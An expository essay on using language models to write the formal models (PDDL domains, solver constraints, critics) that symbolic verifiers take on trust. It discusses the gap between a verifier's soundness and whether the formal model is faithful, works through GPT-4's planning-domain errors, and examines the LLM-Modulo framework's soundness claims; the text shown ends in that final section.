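# Language Models as Authors of the Formal Models That Symbolic Verifiers Rely On

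## What a symbolic verifier guarantees, and what it takes on trust

A symbolic verifier is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a plan, an answer, a piece of software or a mathematical proof satisfies a formal description. Such programs have long been used in fields where failure has serious consequences, such as aviation and medical devices. In recent years researchers have coupled them with language models, whose output is fluent and often right but not guaranteed to be. In the simplest arrangement, the language model suggests an answer and the verifier checks it. In a growing number of systems, the language model also writes the formal model, which is everything the verifier takes as given, including the available actions, the rules, the definitions, and the statement or requirement under test.

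A verifier can work correctly and still pass a useless program. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) imagined a programmer who wants to factor numbers and specifies that, given a number C, the program must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to specify that the factors must be other than 1 and C. Even if the programmer adds the condition that neither A nor B may equal 1, the next version could return −1 and −14.

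### Three kinds of verifier

Plan validators work with descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) explains that a planning task in PDDL consists of a domain file, which lists the possible facts and the actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which gives the starting state and the goal. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. A validator takes the two files and a finished plan. For each action in turn, it checks that the preconditions hold in the current state and then applies the effects. "Accepted" means that every step is possible in the world as the files describe it and that the goal holds at the end. If the domain file omits the condition that a truck needs fuel, the validator will accept a plan in which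 a truck drives without any.

An SMT solver takes a list of variables and a set of logical and arithmetical constraints on them. It returns values that satisfy every constraint or reports that none exist, though on hard inputs it may do neither. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using Z3, a widely used solver, in which a user wants to find a day when three people can meet. David can do Monday or Tuesday, Emma Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex Tuesday or Thursday. The language model's first set of constraints requires each person to be free on at least one of their two days, and all three to be free on some day. These constraints don't rule out Emma and Alex also being free on Monday, so the solver may return Monday, or any of the other three days, as a correct solution of the constraints as written. Adding six constraints,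 one for each day that each person is busy, leaves only Tuesday.

Solvers can also test whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The user adds the negation of the conclusion to the rules and asks for an assignment that satisfies them all. If none exists, the conclusion follows. A missing rule tends to make a valid conclusion fail this test. If the rules contradict each other, every conclusion passes, because no assignment satisfies the rules even without the negation.

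Proof checkers take a statement and a proof of it. Lean, a formal language and proof checker for mathematics and software, has a small trusted core called the kernel. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in the much larger machinery that helps people construct them does not threaten soundness. Acceptance means that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, note that anyone can write down a complicated formula and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, but a proof of that formula may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches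 the claim.

### Conformance, faithfulness and a bound on error

All of these cases involve conformance and faithfulness. Conformance means that the object being checked satisfies the formal model, and a verifier can decide this. The verifier does not check faithfulness (some authors say fidelity), which means that the formal model matches what its author meant or what holds in the world. An object that passes the check but violates what the author meant gives false assurance.

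No formal model is literally faithful, because every such description has to leave things out, as Smith insisted. A formula for drug doses includes the patient's weight and omits the patient's taste in music. A model can be called faithful only in the sense that its omissions make no difference for the uses its author has in mind, and that is a judgment about those uses that can't be made from the formula alone. Mensfelt and colleagues face the same difficulty in defining autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language. Their definition requires the two texts to be equivalent in meaning by some stated criterion. That criterion is hard to specify because ordinary language is ambiguous, so they pair it with a computable approximation, which they call a validation criterion. Automatic tests of faithfulness are approximations of this kind, so although they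 catch errors, a formal model can pass them all and still be wrong.

A verifier is sound if it accepts only what follows from its formal model. A sound verifier therefore guarantees that whatever it accepts is right, provided the formal model is faithful.

A bound on the error rate follows in two steps. Call an accepted result wrong if it violates what the author meant or does not hold in the world, and split the accepted results by whether the formal model behind them is faithful:

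P(wrong | accepted) = P(wrong | accepted, faithful) × P(faithful | accepted) + P(wrong | accepted, unfaithful) × P(unfaithful | accepted)

With a sound verifier the first product is zero, because nothing accepted under a faithful formal model is wrong. In the second product the factor P(wrong | accepted, unfaithful) is at most 1. What remains is

P(wrong | accepted) ≤ P(formal model unfaithful | accepted).

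In a hypothetical example, a language model writes a separate formal model for each of 1,000 tasks, and 100 of them are unfaithful. The verifier accepts a solution in 600 of the 900 faithful cases. It accepts 90 of the 100 unfaithful ones, because the typical fault is a forgotten condition, which makes acceptance easier. Of the 690 accepted solutions, 90 rest on an unfaithful formal model, so the bound is 90/690, or about 13 percent, although only 10 percent of the formal models were unfaithful. If the typical fault had instead blocked solutions, so that the verifier accepted only 10 of the 100, the bound would be 10/610, or under 2 percent. The relevant figure is therefore the share of unfaithful formal models among accepted cases, not among all cases, and it depends on whether the faults make acceptance easier or harder.

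The sign is ≤ because a fault may not affect a given result. If only 40 of the 90 faults in the first example affect the answer, the true error rate is 40/690, about 6 percent. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) reports that colleagues found flaws in some of his formal specifications, but none of the flaws overturned the theorem he had claimed. He derives an inequality of the same form for software: the probability of failure is below the probability that the software is imperfect. He calls software "perfect" if it never fails in operation, which requires the requirements to be right, and "correct" if it only meets its requirements.

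Soundness is an assumption, and dropping it adds a second term to the bound, the probability that the verifier was at fault. Rushby expects this term to be small. He ranks wrong formalization as the top hazard of formal verification, followed by gaps in what the analysis covers, with an unsound prover a distant third. He knew of no false result from a major verification system that had reached wider use. He suggests that an assessor might reasonably put the chance of a faulty formalization near one in ten thousand, and that of a faulty prover at one in a hundred thousand or less. These figures are an expert's judgments, not measurements, and they presuppose specialists who test their own formal statements by proving things that should follow and looking for counterexamples to things that should not. The figures can't be carried over to formal models written by a language model, which need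 their own measurements.

A single formal model used for many questions is either faithful or not, so a figure such as a 5 percent chance that it is unfaithful expresses an assessor's doubt, not a frequency. If the model is unfaithful, the same fault can recur in every question that involves the faulty part.

### What a language model can contribute

A language model may supply a candidate solution, such as a plan, a meeting day, or a proof. The verifier checks the candidate, so the reliability of its source hardly matters, and a bad candidate only wastes time. Lean's comparator tool takes this idea furthest. It is meant for cases where whoever wrote the proof may be trying to cheat, and Lean's manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the possibly malicious ones. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox,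 replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement the user wrote. Even then, one of the remaining assumptions listed in the manual is that the user made no error in that statement.

A language model may also write the formal model, and the verifier cannot guarantee that this formal model is accurate. A verifier will reject a file with broken syntax, and some verifiers can detect contradictions among the rules, but a file that omits a necessary precondition can still be valid input.

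The third possibility is easier to overlook, because the formal model may be accurate. Someone still has to translate each question into its vocabulary. Suppose specialists have formalized a company's leave policy by hand, including a rule that grants parental leave after twelve months of service. An employee writes that she started in the spring of last year and then spent some months abroad without pay. A language model has to turn this into a number of months of service. If it writes 14 where the company would count 11, the solver will apply faithful rules correctly and conclude that she is entitled to leave when she is not. For the bound, such a mistranslation counts as an unfaithful formal model, because the verifier takes the translated facts as given. Careful work on the rules does not reduce this risk, which recurs with every new question, whereas a faulty rule has to be repaired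 only once.

### The older debate on program verification

Computer scientists argued about this gap long before language models existed. Smith wrote his paper for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, and his main example was a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The officers who assessed the threat judged an attack implausible and did nothing. Smith saw no reason to think a proof of correctness would have helped. Such a proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both using the same simplified model of the world, so if the model omits the moon, the proof does too. He said there was no theory at all of how the model relates to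 the world, and he wanted his colleagues to speak of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further. He argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what a program will do was "not even a theoretical possibility". The article caused an uproar, and a letter to the journal, printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, protested that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

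The logician Jon Barwise gave the most useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He pointed out that all applied mathematics yields conditionals, in which the theorem holds of the world if the axioms are true of it, or if the mathematical description fits. Usually nobody can prove that the condition is met, but people can have good grounds for believing it, and for computers the grounds are unusually good. Barwise called confusing a description with the thing it describes the "Fallacy of Identification". Practitioners said much the same. Fetzer's Usenet post *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990) quotes the verification researcher J Moore, who had written that "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Moore's statement accurately describes what a verifier delivers, although Fetzer quoted it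 to mock it.

*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system-safety mailing list, briefly refutes the claim that programs cannot be verified. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, the proof takes a single inference. The example also shows how little verification can establish, because every program meets such a specification.

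Smith's worry is more pressing than Fetzer's. Fetzer's concerns the step from a proof to a physical machine, and testing covers a good part of it. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. He cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, whose developers still test its speed, its fit with other software, and whether its programming interface is what they intended. That last test addresses Smith's worry, the gap between a description and what people wanted. Barwise also thought this was the harder part, because he considered a computer easy to describe compared with describing its users and surroundings adequately. Smith's gap is the one at issue when a language model writes the formal model.

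### Why people stopped writing every formal model by hand

Smith's example of a refrigerator shows how much work a specification takes. A buyer wants a contract that all acceptable refrigerators satisfy and no unacceptable ones do. The draft specifies an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under $100 and a volume of half a cubic meter. It allows a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or throws objects at whoever opens the door. It also rules out a good refrigerator if a customer runs a toaster inside it. The writer has to describe the appliance, its surroundings and its proper use, and cannot rely on the common sense that human readers bring to a contract.

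Few people are trained to write formal models, and those who are make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues blame the slow spread of formal methods on steep learning curves, unfriendly tools, heavy computation and the need for specialists. Rushby recalls that researchers mechanically analyzed a number of specifications in the formal notation Z, some of them of industrial significance, and found flaws in most. Paulson says verification is so expensive that teams sometimes assume the less critical functions are correct. A language model should therefore be compared with human authors who make mistakes.

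Language models looked like a way around the expense, because they translate well between languages. Mensfelt and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on translating ordinary language into formal languages for mathematics, logical inference, planning and knowledge representation. Zhang and colleagues hope such systems will let experts in other fields use formal methods with little training. But Smith observed that trying to prove a program correct forces its author to spell out assumptions, and that many bugs are found during the attempt rather than through the finished proof. Someone who has a language model write the formal model skips that exercise, and people who could not have written the formal model themselves will also find it hard to read it and notice what is missing.

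## GPT-4 writes a planning model for a household robot

In early attempts to plan with language models, researchers asked for the plan itself. Given a task such as putting an orange in the fridge, the language model listed steps that the robot often could not have carried out, for instance because a drawer was still closed. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, write the domain model, which describes what each action requires and changes. They left the search for a plan to a classical planner because they expected GPT-4 to be better at describing actions than at finding the right sequence of them.

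### An action in PDDL

The paper introduces PDDL with an action from Blocksworld, a toy world in which a robot arm moves blocks around on a table. With the names shortened, the action of putting a block down looks like this:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters   (?b - block)
  :precondition (holding ?b)
  :effect       (and (not (holding ?b))
                     (clear ?b)
                     (hand-empty)
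                     (on-table ?b)))
```

Here ?b stands for any block. The arm can put down a block only if it is holding that block. Afterwards the arm no longer holds the block, nothing is on top of the block, the hand is empty and the block is on the table. Terms such as "holding" and "on-table" are predicates. A predicate applied to a particular object is a fact, such as "block A is on the table". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment.

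Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The action is possible in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A negative precondition requires that a fact be absent. Facts that the effects do not mention stay the same. The planner has no other information about the action, so if the author forgot the effect "hand-empty", the arm could put down one block but never pick up another.

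### How GPT-4 built the domain models

The household robot has one arm and 22 actions, including opening a cabinet, slicing food and emptying a vacuum cleaner. GPT-4 modeled the actions one at a time. Each prompt contained general instructions, two worked examples from Blocksworld, a description of the robot and the house, a short English description of the action, and a list of the predicates available so far. For many actions, the researchers added constraints, for example that a cabinet must be open before the robot takes anything out of it.

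The list of predicates starts empty. GPT-4 invents the ones it needs for the first action, defines each in English, and adds them to the list, which later prompts include. This keeps the vocabulary consistent, because a planner compares names, not meanings. If one action made "holding cup" true and another required "grasping cup", the first would not meet the second's requirement. After the last action, GPT-4 goes through every action again with the complete list, since an action written early may depend on a predicate introduced later. For instance, until GPT-4 writes the action for opening furniture, it may overlook that furniture can be closed.

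Simple scripts and VAL, a standard PDDL validator, caught errors of form. Guan and colleagues relied on people to catch errors about the world. Because every predicate has an English definition, a language model can translate an action back into English, and a user who cannot read PDDL can point out mistakes in ordinary words. GPT-4 then revises the PDDL. A correction to the domain model applies to every later plan, so the user doesn't have to repeat an objection each time the mistake returns, as they would when correcting individual plans.

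### 59 errors

Besides the household domain, the experiment covered two domains from planning competitions: Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, and Tyreworld, where a robot changes a tire. Graduate students who knew PDDL marked everything that needed changing in the generated domain models. The last column below gives the size of each corrected domain model, counted in parameters and literals (single facts or their negations).

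| Domain | Errors by GPT-4 | Errors by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Actions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 2 | 38 | 6 | 54 |
| Tyreworld | 4 | 94+ | 13 | 108 |
| Household | 53 | 218+ | 22 | 271 |

The plus signs mark output so garbled that the students could not settle on an exact number of errors. Of GPT-4's 59 errors, 3 were syntactic and 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. The count excludes the simplest syntax errors, which the scripts sent back to GPT-4. It also gives all corrections equal weight, although some errors were only redundant conditions.

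GPT-4 made about one error for every five parameters and literals in the household domain, and one for every 27 in each of Logistics and Tyreworld. The latter two are published benchmarks, so its training data may have included versions of them. The household error rate is probably the better guide to how GPT-4 would perform in a new domain.

The experts then described the 56 factual errors to GPT-4 in English, and it took 59 messages to remove them all. One of the three extra messages repeated an objection, and the other two dealt with new errors that GPT-4 had introduced while correcting old ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same task, left some errors uncorrected and added others.

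GPT-4 could therefore carry out corrections reliably. It is less clear whether ordinary users could have found the errors, because the people who found them were trained in PDDL, and some of their messages, such as "?p has to be a pan", closely resembled the code. Guan and colleagues did not expect users to catch every factual error by reading, since people may become aware of a constraint only when they see a plan that violates it. Later systems try to replace the experts with feedback from software. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) presents one such system and classifies the 2023 method as needing human intervention.

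### Planning with the corrected models

All the planning results come from domain models that humans had corrected, although the results table labels them "LLM-acquired". Guan and colleagues give no success rate for the domain models as GPT-4 first wrote them.

The evaluation used 48 tasks, 27 in the household and 21 in Logistics. Each task came with a starting state, and GPT-4 translated the user's instruction into a PDDL goal. Fast Downward, a classical planner, found valid plans for 95 percent of the household tasks and all of the Logistics tasks. When GPT-4 planned alone, with the actions described to it in English, it solved 15 percent of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks, because it constantly overlooked preconditions.

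In a third arrangement, GPT-4 proposed a plan and VAL checked it against the corrected domain model. GPT-4 then received the unmet conditions in English and tried again, with at most eight rounds of feedback per task. Success rose to 48 percent and 33 percent, though GPT-4 often got stuck repeating the same plan. Some of the same researchers later developed this arrangement into the LLM-Modulo architecture.

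No robot carried out any of these plans. A plan counted as valid if it satisfied the corrected domain model, so the 95 and 100 percent figures measure conformance to that model. How faithfully the model represents the household depends on the students' corrections. Guan and colleagues warn in their appendix that a wrong domain model might be "inadvertently certified correct" by the humans who check it.

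Fast Downward failed some of the household tasks only because GPT-4 had mistranslated their goals. The students' corrections to the domain model could not prevent these errors. Newer language models still mistranslate goals at a similar rate. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six of them translate goals written by video game testers. All six got more than 92 percent right, and the best got 96 percent.

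Some instructions could not be translated fully. One asked the robot to put a fork, a spoon and a knife on the dining table, taking the fork first and the knife last. The predicates GPT-4 had invented can describe where the cutlery ends up but not the order in which the robot moved it, so a validator will accept a plan in which the robot fetches the knife first. GPT-4's own plans all followed the requested order, although many would have failed for other reasons.

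GPT-4's low scores when planning alone no longer reflect how well language models can plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, many far larger than those in earlier tests, and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner 234, while GPT-3.5 solved none. Results still vary widely. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that four language models failed on most of the test problems, even though these needed only 2 to 30 actions, and that the most frequent cause was ignored preconditions. It attributes performance mainly to the underlying language model, which may explain the difference between the two studies. However, Corrêa and colleagues gave every language model a finished domain file, and better planning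 from such a file does not correct errors in it.

### A cup on a book

One of the 53 household errors is a missing precondition for picking up an object from a piece of furniture. GPT-4 left out the condition that nothing is on top of the object. It included six other preconditions: the robot is at the furniture, the object is on or in the furniture, the robot is able to pick the object up, the object is not on top of another object, the gripper is empty, and the furniture is open if it can be opened.

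The researchers had told GPT-4 that the object to pick up should not be stacked on other household items, and it wrote exactly that. But it left out the precondition that nothing be on top of the object, even though the prompt's worked example of picking up a block required the block to be clear. By the second pass, GPT-4 had also defined its own predicate for household objects with nothing on top of them. The same omission recurs in at least four other actions, including opening and closing a lunch box.

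Suppose a book lies on a side table with a cup on top of it. The robot stands at the table with an empty gripper, and its task is to put the book on a shelf. Under GPT-4's domain model this plan works:

1. Pick up the book from the side table.
2. Go to the shelf.
3. Put the book on the shelf.

A validator checks the plan step by step against the same domain model. At step 1 all six preconditions hold, since the book rests directly on the table and on no other object. The validator deletes the fact that the book is on the table and adds the fact that the robot is holding it. The next two steps also pass and leave the book on the shelf, so the validator accepts the plan. The cup is still on the side table in the plan's final state because none of the actions' effects involve it, although in a real room it would probably be on the floor.

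A plan that works needs five steps:

1. Lift the cup off the book.
2. Put the cup on the side table.
3. Pick up the book.
4. Go to the shelf.
5. Put the book on the shelf.

After the experts' correction, the precondition requires a stackable object to be neither on top of another object nor underneath one. The validator now rejects the three-step plan at its first step and accepts the five-step plan. Only the domain model changed between the two runs.

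### Missing and superfluous preconditions

Leaving out a precondition and adding an unnecessary one have opposite consequences. Let T be the true domain model and M a generated one with the same actions and effects, and suppose that M lacks some preconditions, so that pre_M(a) ⊆ pre_T(a) for every action a. Take any plan that works under T. Both domain models start from the same state. The first action's preconditions under T hold there, so its preconditions under M, which are among them, hold too. Since the effects are identical, both domain models arrive at the same second state, and the argument repeats until the goal. Therefore

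plans(T) ⊆ plans(M).

M keeps every good plan, and any plan it adds is bad. If M has extra preconditions instead, the same argument gives plans(M) ⊆ plans(T). Every plan M allows will work, but M may exclude some or all of the good plans. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, use the same two inclusions to classify domain models. They call the too-strict kind "sound" and the too-permissive kind "complete", so in their usage soundness is a property of the domain model, not the verifier.

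People tend to notice a superfluous precondition when the planner reports that no plan exists for a task they know to be possible. In Tyreworld, for example, GPT-4 wrote an action for removing a nut from a wheel hub that required the nut to be in the hub and in the robot's hand at the same time, so no plan could undo a fastened hub. To find such faults, Guan and colleagues suggest that the user write a plan that ought to work and run it through the validator, which reports the first step with an unmet precondition.

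A missing precondition gives no such signal, because the planner still returns a plan and the validator accepts it. The error is found only if someone notices it in the plan or the robot fails when it tries to carry the plan out. Missing preconditions can therefore make unfaithful formal models more common among accepted results than among all results.

The rule has exceptions. A superfluous precondition may go unnoticed if the planner can find a plan that avoids it. Errors in effects can allow bad plans or block good ones. GPT-4 left out that the robot can no longer pick up food once it has been mashed, which allows plans that will fail. It also left out that the robot holds the nut after taking it off, which blocks plans that put the same nut back.

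Some errors are of both kinds at once. Guan and colleagues describe GPT-4's action for slicing food as impossible to perform, because it requires the food to be both on a cutting board and directly on the furniture. The version printed in their appendix is more permissive. It requires the food and the board to be on the same piece of furniture but does not require the food to be on the board, so a plan could have the robot slice an apple on the bare countertop beside the board.

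When failure has serious consequences, it can be worth deliberately making preconditions too strict. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, derive preconditions from recordings of successful plans. For each action, they require every fact that held every time the agent performed it. The true preconditions must be among these facts, so none can be missing. In their example, a truck drives from A to B to fetch a package. After one recording, the learned action requires a package to be waiting at B, and a second recording removes this condition. Every plan the planner finds works, but sometimes it finds none although one exists. The number of recordings needed to make that rare grows roughly with the number of actions times the number of state variables. GPT-4 worked from English descriptions without any recordings, and nothing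 in that procedure favors preconditions that are too strict over ones that are too loose.

### Why planners find the gaps

An M with missing preconditions still allows every plan that T allows, so its shortest plan is never longer than T's. It will often be shorter, because meeting a precondition usually takes extra actions. Moving the cup takes two extra actions, so a planner that returns the shortest plan must choose the three-step plan that topples the cup.

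GPT-4's Logistics model had a similar gap: it omitted the condition that planes fly only between airports. Suppose a package at an airport has to go to a warehouse in another city. The true domain model requires six actions if a truck is already waiting at the other airport: load the plane, fly, unload, load the truck, drive and unload. GPT-4's version lets the plane fly directly to the warehouse, so the plan needs only three. Many planners do not guarantee the shortest plan, but their search usually favors states that seem close to the goal, and omitting a condition can put the goal fewer actions away.

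A classical planner also lacks the habit that would lead most people to move the cup first, so the missing precondition does more harm than it would if people wrote the plans. In Guan and colleagues' household plans, the classical planner occasionally did odd things that the domain model allowed, such as putting an unused knife down on a toaster, while GPT-4's plans rarely included such steps. The share of accepted plans that are wrong therefore depends on how the plans are produced as well as on the faults in the domain model.

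Successful plans are weak evidence that a domain model has no such gaps. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examined domain models that o3-mini, a later OpenAI language model, wrote for tasks in a simulated household. Wrong or missing preconditions, such as omitting that the robot must hold an object before putting it somewhere, often had no effect and were present even in successful trials. The fault in GPT-4's pick-up action likewise has no effect until a task involves an object with something on top of it.

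## The LLM-Modulo proposal and its claim of soundness

In the household experiment, GPT-4 planned better when it received VAL's list of unmet preconditions and could try again. Some of the same researchers built a general architecture around this arrangement. They call it LLM-Modulo, after satisfiability modulo theories, the technique behind SMT solvers, in which a general search procedure proposes assignments and specialized procedures check them. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but that a system can safely use their guesses if external verifiers test every one. They also think that using language models only to translate problems for a solver asks too little of them, and that such a one-way pipeline should not be called neuro-symbolic.

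### Proposals and criticism

The language model reads a problem statement and guesses a plan. A bank of critics, components that examine a proposed solution and report faults, then tests it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible at the point where it occurs, whether the timing works and whether resources suffice. The hard critic can be VAL for plans in PDDL, and a simulator or a set of unit tests elsewhere. Soft critics assess style and preference, such as whether a robot's behavior would make sense to a person watching it. A language model would be a poor basis for a guarantee of correctness, but it may serve as a soft critic because the guarantee rests on the hard critics alone. *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), a set of lecture slides, reports a test in which GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, criticized videos of robots.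 It caught 69 percent of the undesirable behaviors, and only 62 percent of its criticisms were valid.

A controller pools the critics' objections and turns them into the next prompt. It may pass them on one by one, have a language model summarize them, or add instructions that encourage a different guess. Feedback can be a bare "try again", a list of faults or a suggested repair. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of feedback on calendar scheduling. Reporting only the first fault worked about as well as reporting all of them, and a bare rejection worked worse. The loop ends when the hard critics accept a plan or the allotted rounds run out.

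People stay outside this loop because prompting by hand takes too long, and because someone who knows the answer may give it away without noticing, as Clever Hans's owner did when the horse seemed to do arithmetic. Experts help once per domain, when the system acquires its domain model, and end users help once per problem, when they complete the problem statement.

Kambhampati and colleagues prefer critics to solvers because a solver accepts only problems expressed in its formal language. Each critic can check one aspect of a problem while other critics check the rest, so the user can pose problems that no planner could take as input. But the system loses completeness, because it cannot find a plan that the language model never proposes.

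Guessing plans is only one of the jobs the architecture gives to the language model.

| Job of the language model | What can catch its errors |
|---|---|
| Guessing plans | Hard critics |
| Reformatting plans for the critics | Syntax checks, which miss changes of content |
| Completing the problem statement | The end user, once per problem |
| Helping experts obtain the domain model | The experts, once per domain |
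| Writing critics as program code | Compilers for syntax, people for content |
| Listing which critics are needed | People |

Only the guessed plans face a symbolic verifier. The other jobs help to determine what the verifier takes as given.

### Blocks, packages and travel plans

The paper's first case study comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 proposed plans, and VAL checked them against standard planning domain models. Within 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of the tasks in Blocksworld and 70 percent in Logistics. It solved only 10 percent in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block.

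The 82 and 70 percent figures each come from 50 tasks that GPT-4 had already failed on its first attempt, so the position paper understates the results when it describes them as GPT-4's performance improving to those levels. GPT-4 had solved 34 percent of the Blocksworld tasks unaided. If the 50 Blocksworld tasks were typical of its failures, its total success rate there with feedback would be about 88 percent (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.82).

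The second case study uses a travel-planning benchmark. A typical request asks for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person on a budget of $1,400. The position paper puts the improvement at about six times the baselines. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), which gives a more detailed account, reports a 4.6-fold gain for GPT-4-Turbo, from 8 successful plans for 180 requests (4.4 percent) to 37 (20.6 percent). The older GPT-3.5-Turbo went from no successful plans to 9. For most requests, ten rounds of criticism produced no plan that met every constraint.

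These experiments cannot reveal an error in the critics. The researchers turned the benchmark's evaluation rules into critics and then scored the results by the same rules, so every plan that passed all the critics also counted as correct. The scores measure how often a language model finds an acceptable plan. Whether an accepted plan would make a good trip depends on how well the rules are written, which the scores don't measure.

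### Critics that GPT-4-Turbo wrote

According to the position paper, language models can write critics for travel planning and list the critics needed, with light human supervision. In the case study, GPT-4-Turbo wrote code for eight critics. Four checked hard constraints: room type, cuisine, budget and transportation. The other four checked common-sense requirements: complete information, varied restaurants, varied attractions and a valid itinerary. The researchers compared the code with the existing critics and found that it typically needed only small repairs, such as corrected syntax and function calls, to match them. They do not report how many test plans they used or how many content errors they found.

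The success rates do not seem to depend on this generated code. Gundawar and colleagues state that their later evaluation, which includes the same travel benchmark, used the benchmark's own code as critics. The exercise therefore shows that GPT-4-Turbo could reproduce critics that people had already written and could check its code against. In a new domain, there would be no existing critics to use for this check.

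The prompts also specified part of what the critics had to check. For the budget critic, the researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to include transport, three meals and accommodation, and to account for the number of travelers. Suppose the prompt had left out the number of travelers and the code had added up the fares and meals of only one person. If two people with a budget of $1,400 received a plan costing $750 each, the critic would compute $750 and accept a trip that costs $1,500.

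A language model that forgets the second traveler when it writes a plan may well forget that traveler again when it writes the critic that checks the plan. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that one language model's answer is not an independent check on another's, because the two may share sources of error. This concern is stronger when a single model writes both the plan and the critic.

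Omitting a critic can do even more damage than writing one badly. In the travel study, Gundawar and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with only the common-sense critics. The published percentages correspond to 30 plans that met all the common-sense constraints, but only 5 of those also met the hard constraints, such as the budget. A user would therefore have received 30 plans that passed every critic in use, 25 of which were wrong. This is an extreme case because the researchers removed a whole class of critics on purpose, but a system whose author had never thought of budgets would behave in the same way.

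Even a perfect critic can give a wrong verdict if its inputs are wrong. The benchmark's separate test set lacks fields that the critics require, including the budget, the number of people and the length of the trip, so the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo extract them from each request. If it extracts $14,000 instead of $1,400, the budget critic will enforce the wrong limit. GPT-4-Turbo also converted each plan from prose into a structured format before the critics checked it. Their verdict therefore applies to the converted plan, which may differ from the prose plan that a traveler would follow.

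### What the framework inherits

Kambhampati and colleagues state that the framework inherits its soundness from the hard critics. Let Sᵢ be the set of plans that satisfy the formal model behind hard critic i, and let R be the set of plans that do what the user wants in the world. If all n hard critics are sound, then

accepted plans ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

This much is true, and it holds however badly the language model guesses. To conclude that accepted plans are right, one also needs

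S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ⊆ R,

and the soundness of the critics contributes nothing to that. The position paper concedes as much in its discussion of Mystery Blocksworld, where it describes a plan that has passed VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model". Elsewhere it compares critics to the people and programs that review NASA mission plans, which can at best give a "no objection" certificate from their own perspective. The later evaluation drops the qualification. Its abstract promises that the system "can never output any fallacious output", although its introduction makes the weaker claim that the critics deem every solution correct.

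A bank of critics has an advantage over a single domain model. Adding a critic can only shrink the set of plans that all the critics accept, so a critic that is too strict may block good plans but never admits a bad one. If one critic omits a requirement, another may include it. Overlapping critics by different authors therefore protect against missing requirements, except those that all the authors forgot.

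When such a gap exists, repeated guessing leads to false assurance on more tasks. Suppose that in each round the language model produces a good plan with probability 0.10 and a bad plan that slips through the gap with probability 0.02, and that the critics reject everything else. After one round, 2 tasks in 100 end with a bad plan that the critics have accepted. After 15 rounds, the system has accepted a plan for 1 − 0.88¹⁵, or about 85 percent, of the tasks. One accepted plan in six is still bad, so false assurance now affects about 14 tasks in 100. The extra rounds produce bad plans for many tasks that would otherwise have ended with no accepted plan, and good plans for many more.

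### What an expert's approval has to achieve

The architecture relies on experts to make sure that the critics' formal models match the world. The experts review the domain model once, and the system then uses it for every later problem. The wider claim holds only if their approval establishes the inclusion in R for all of those problems, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

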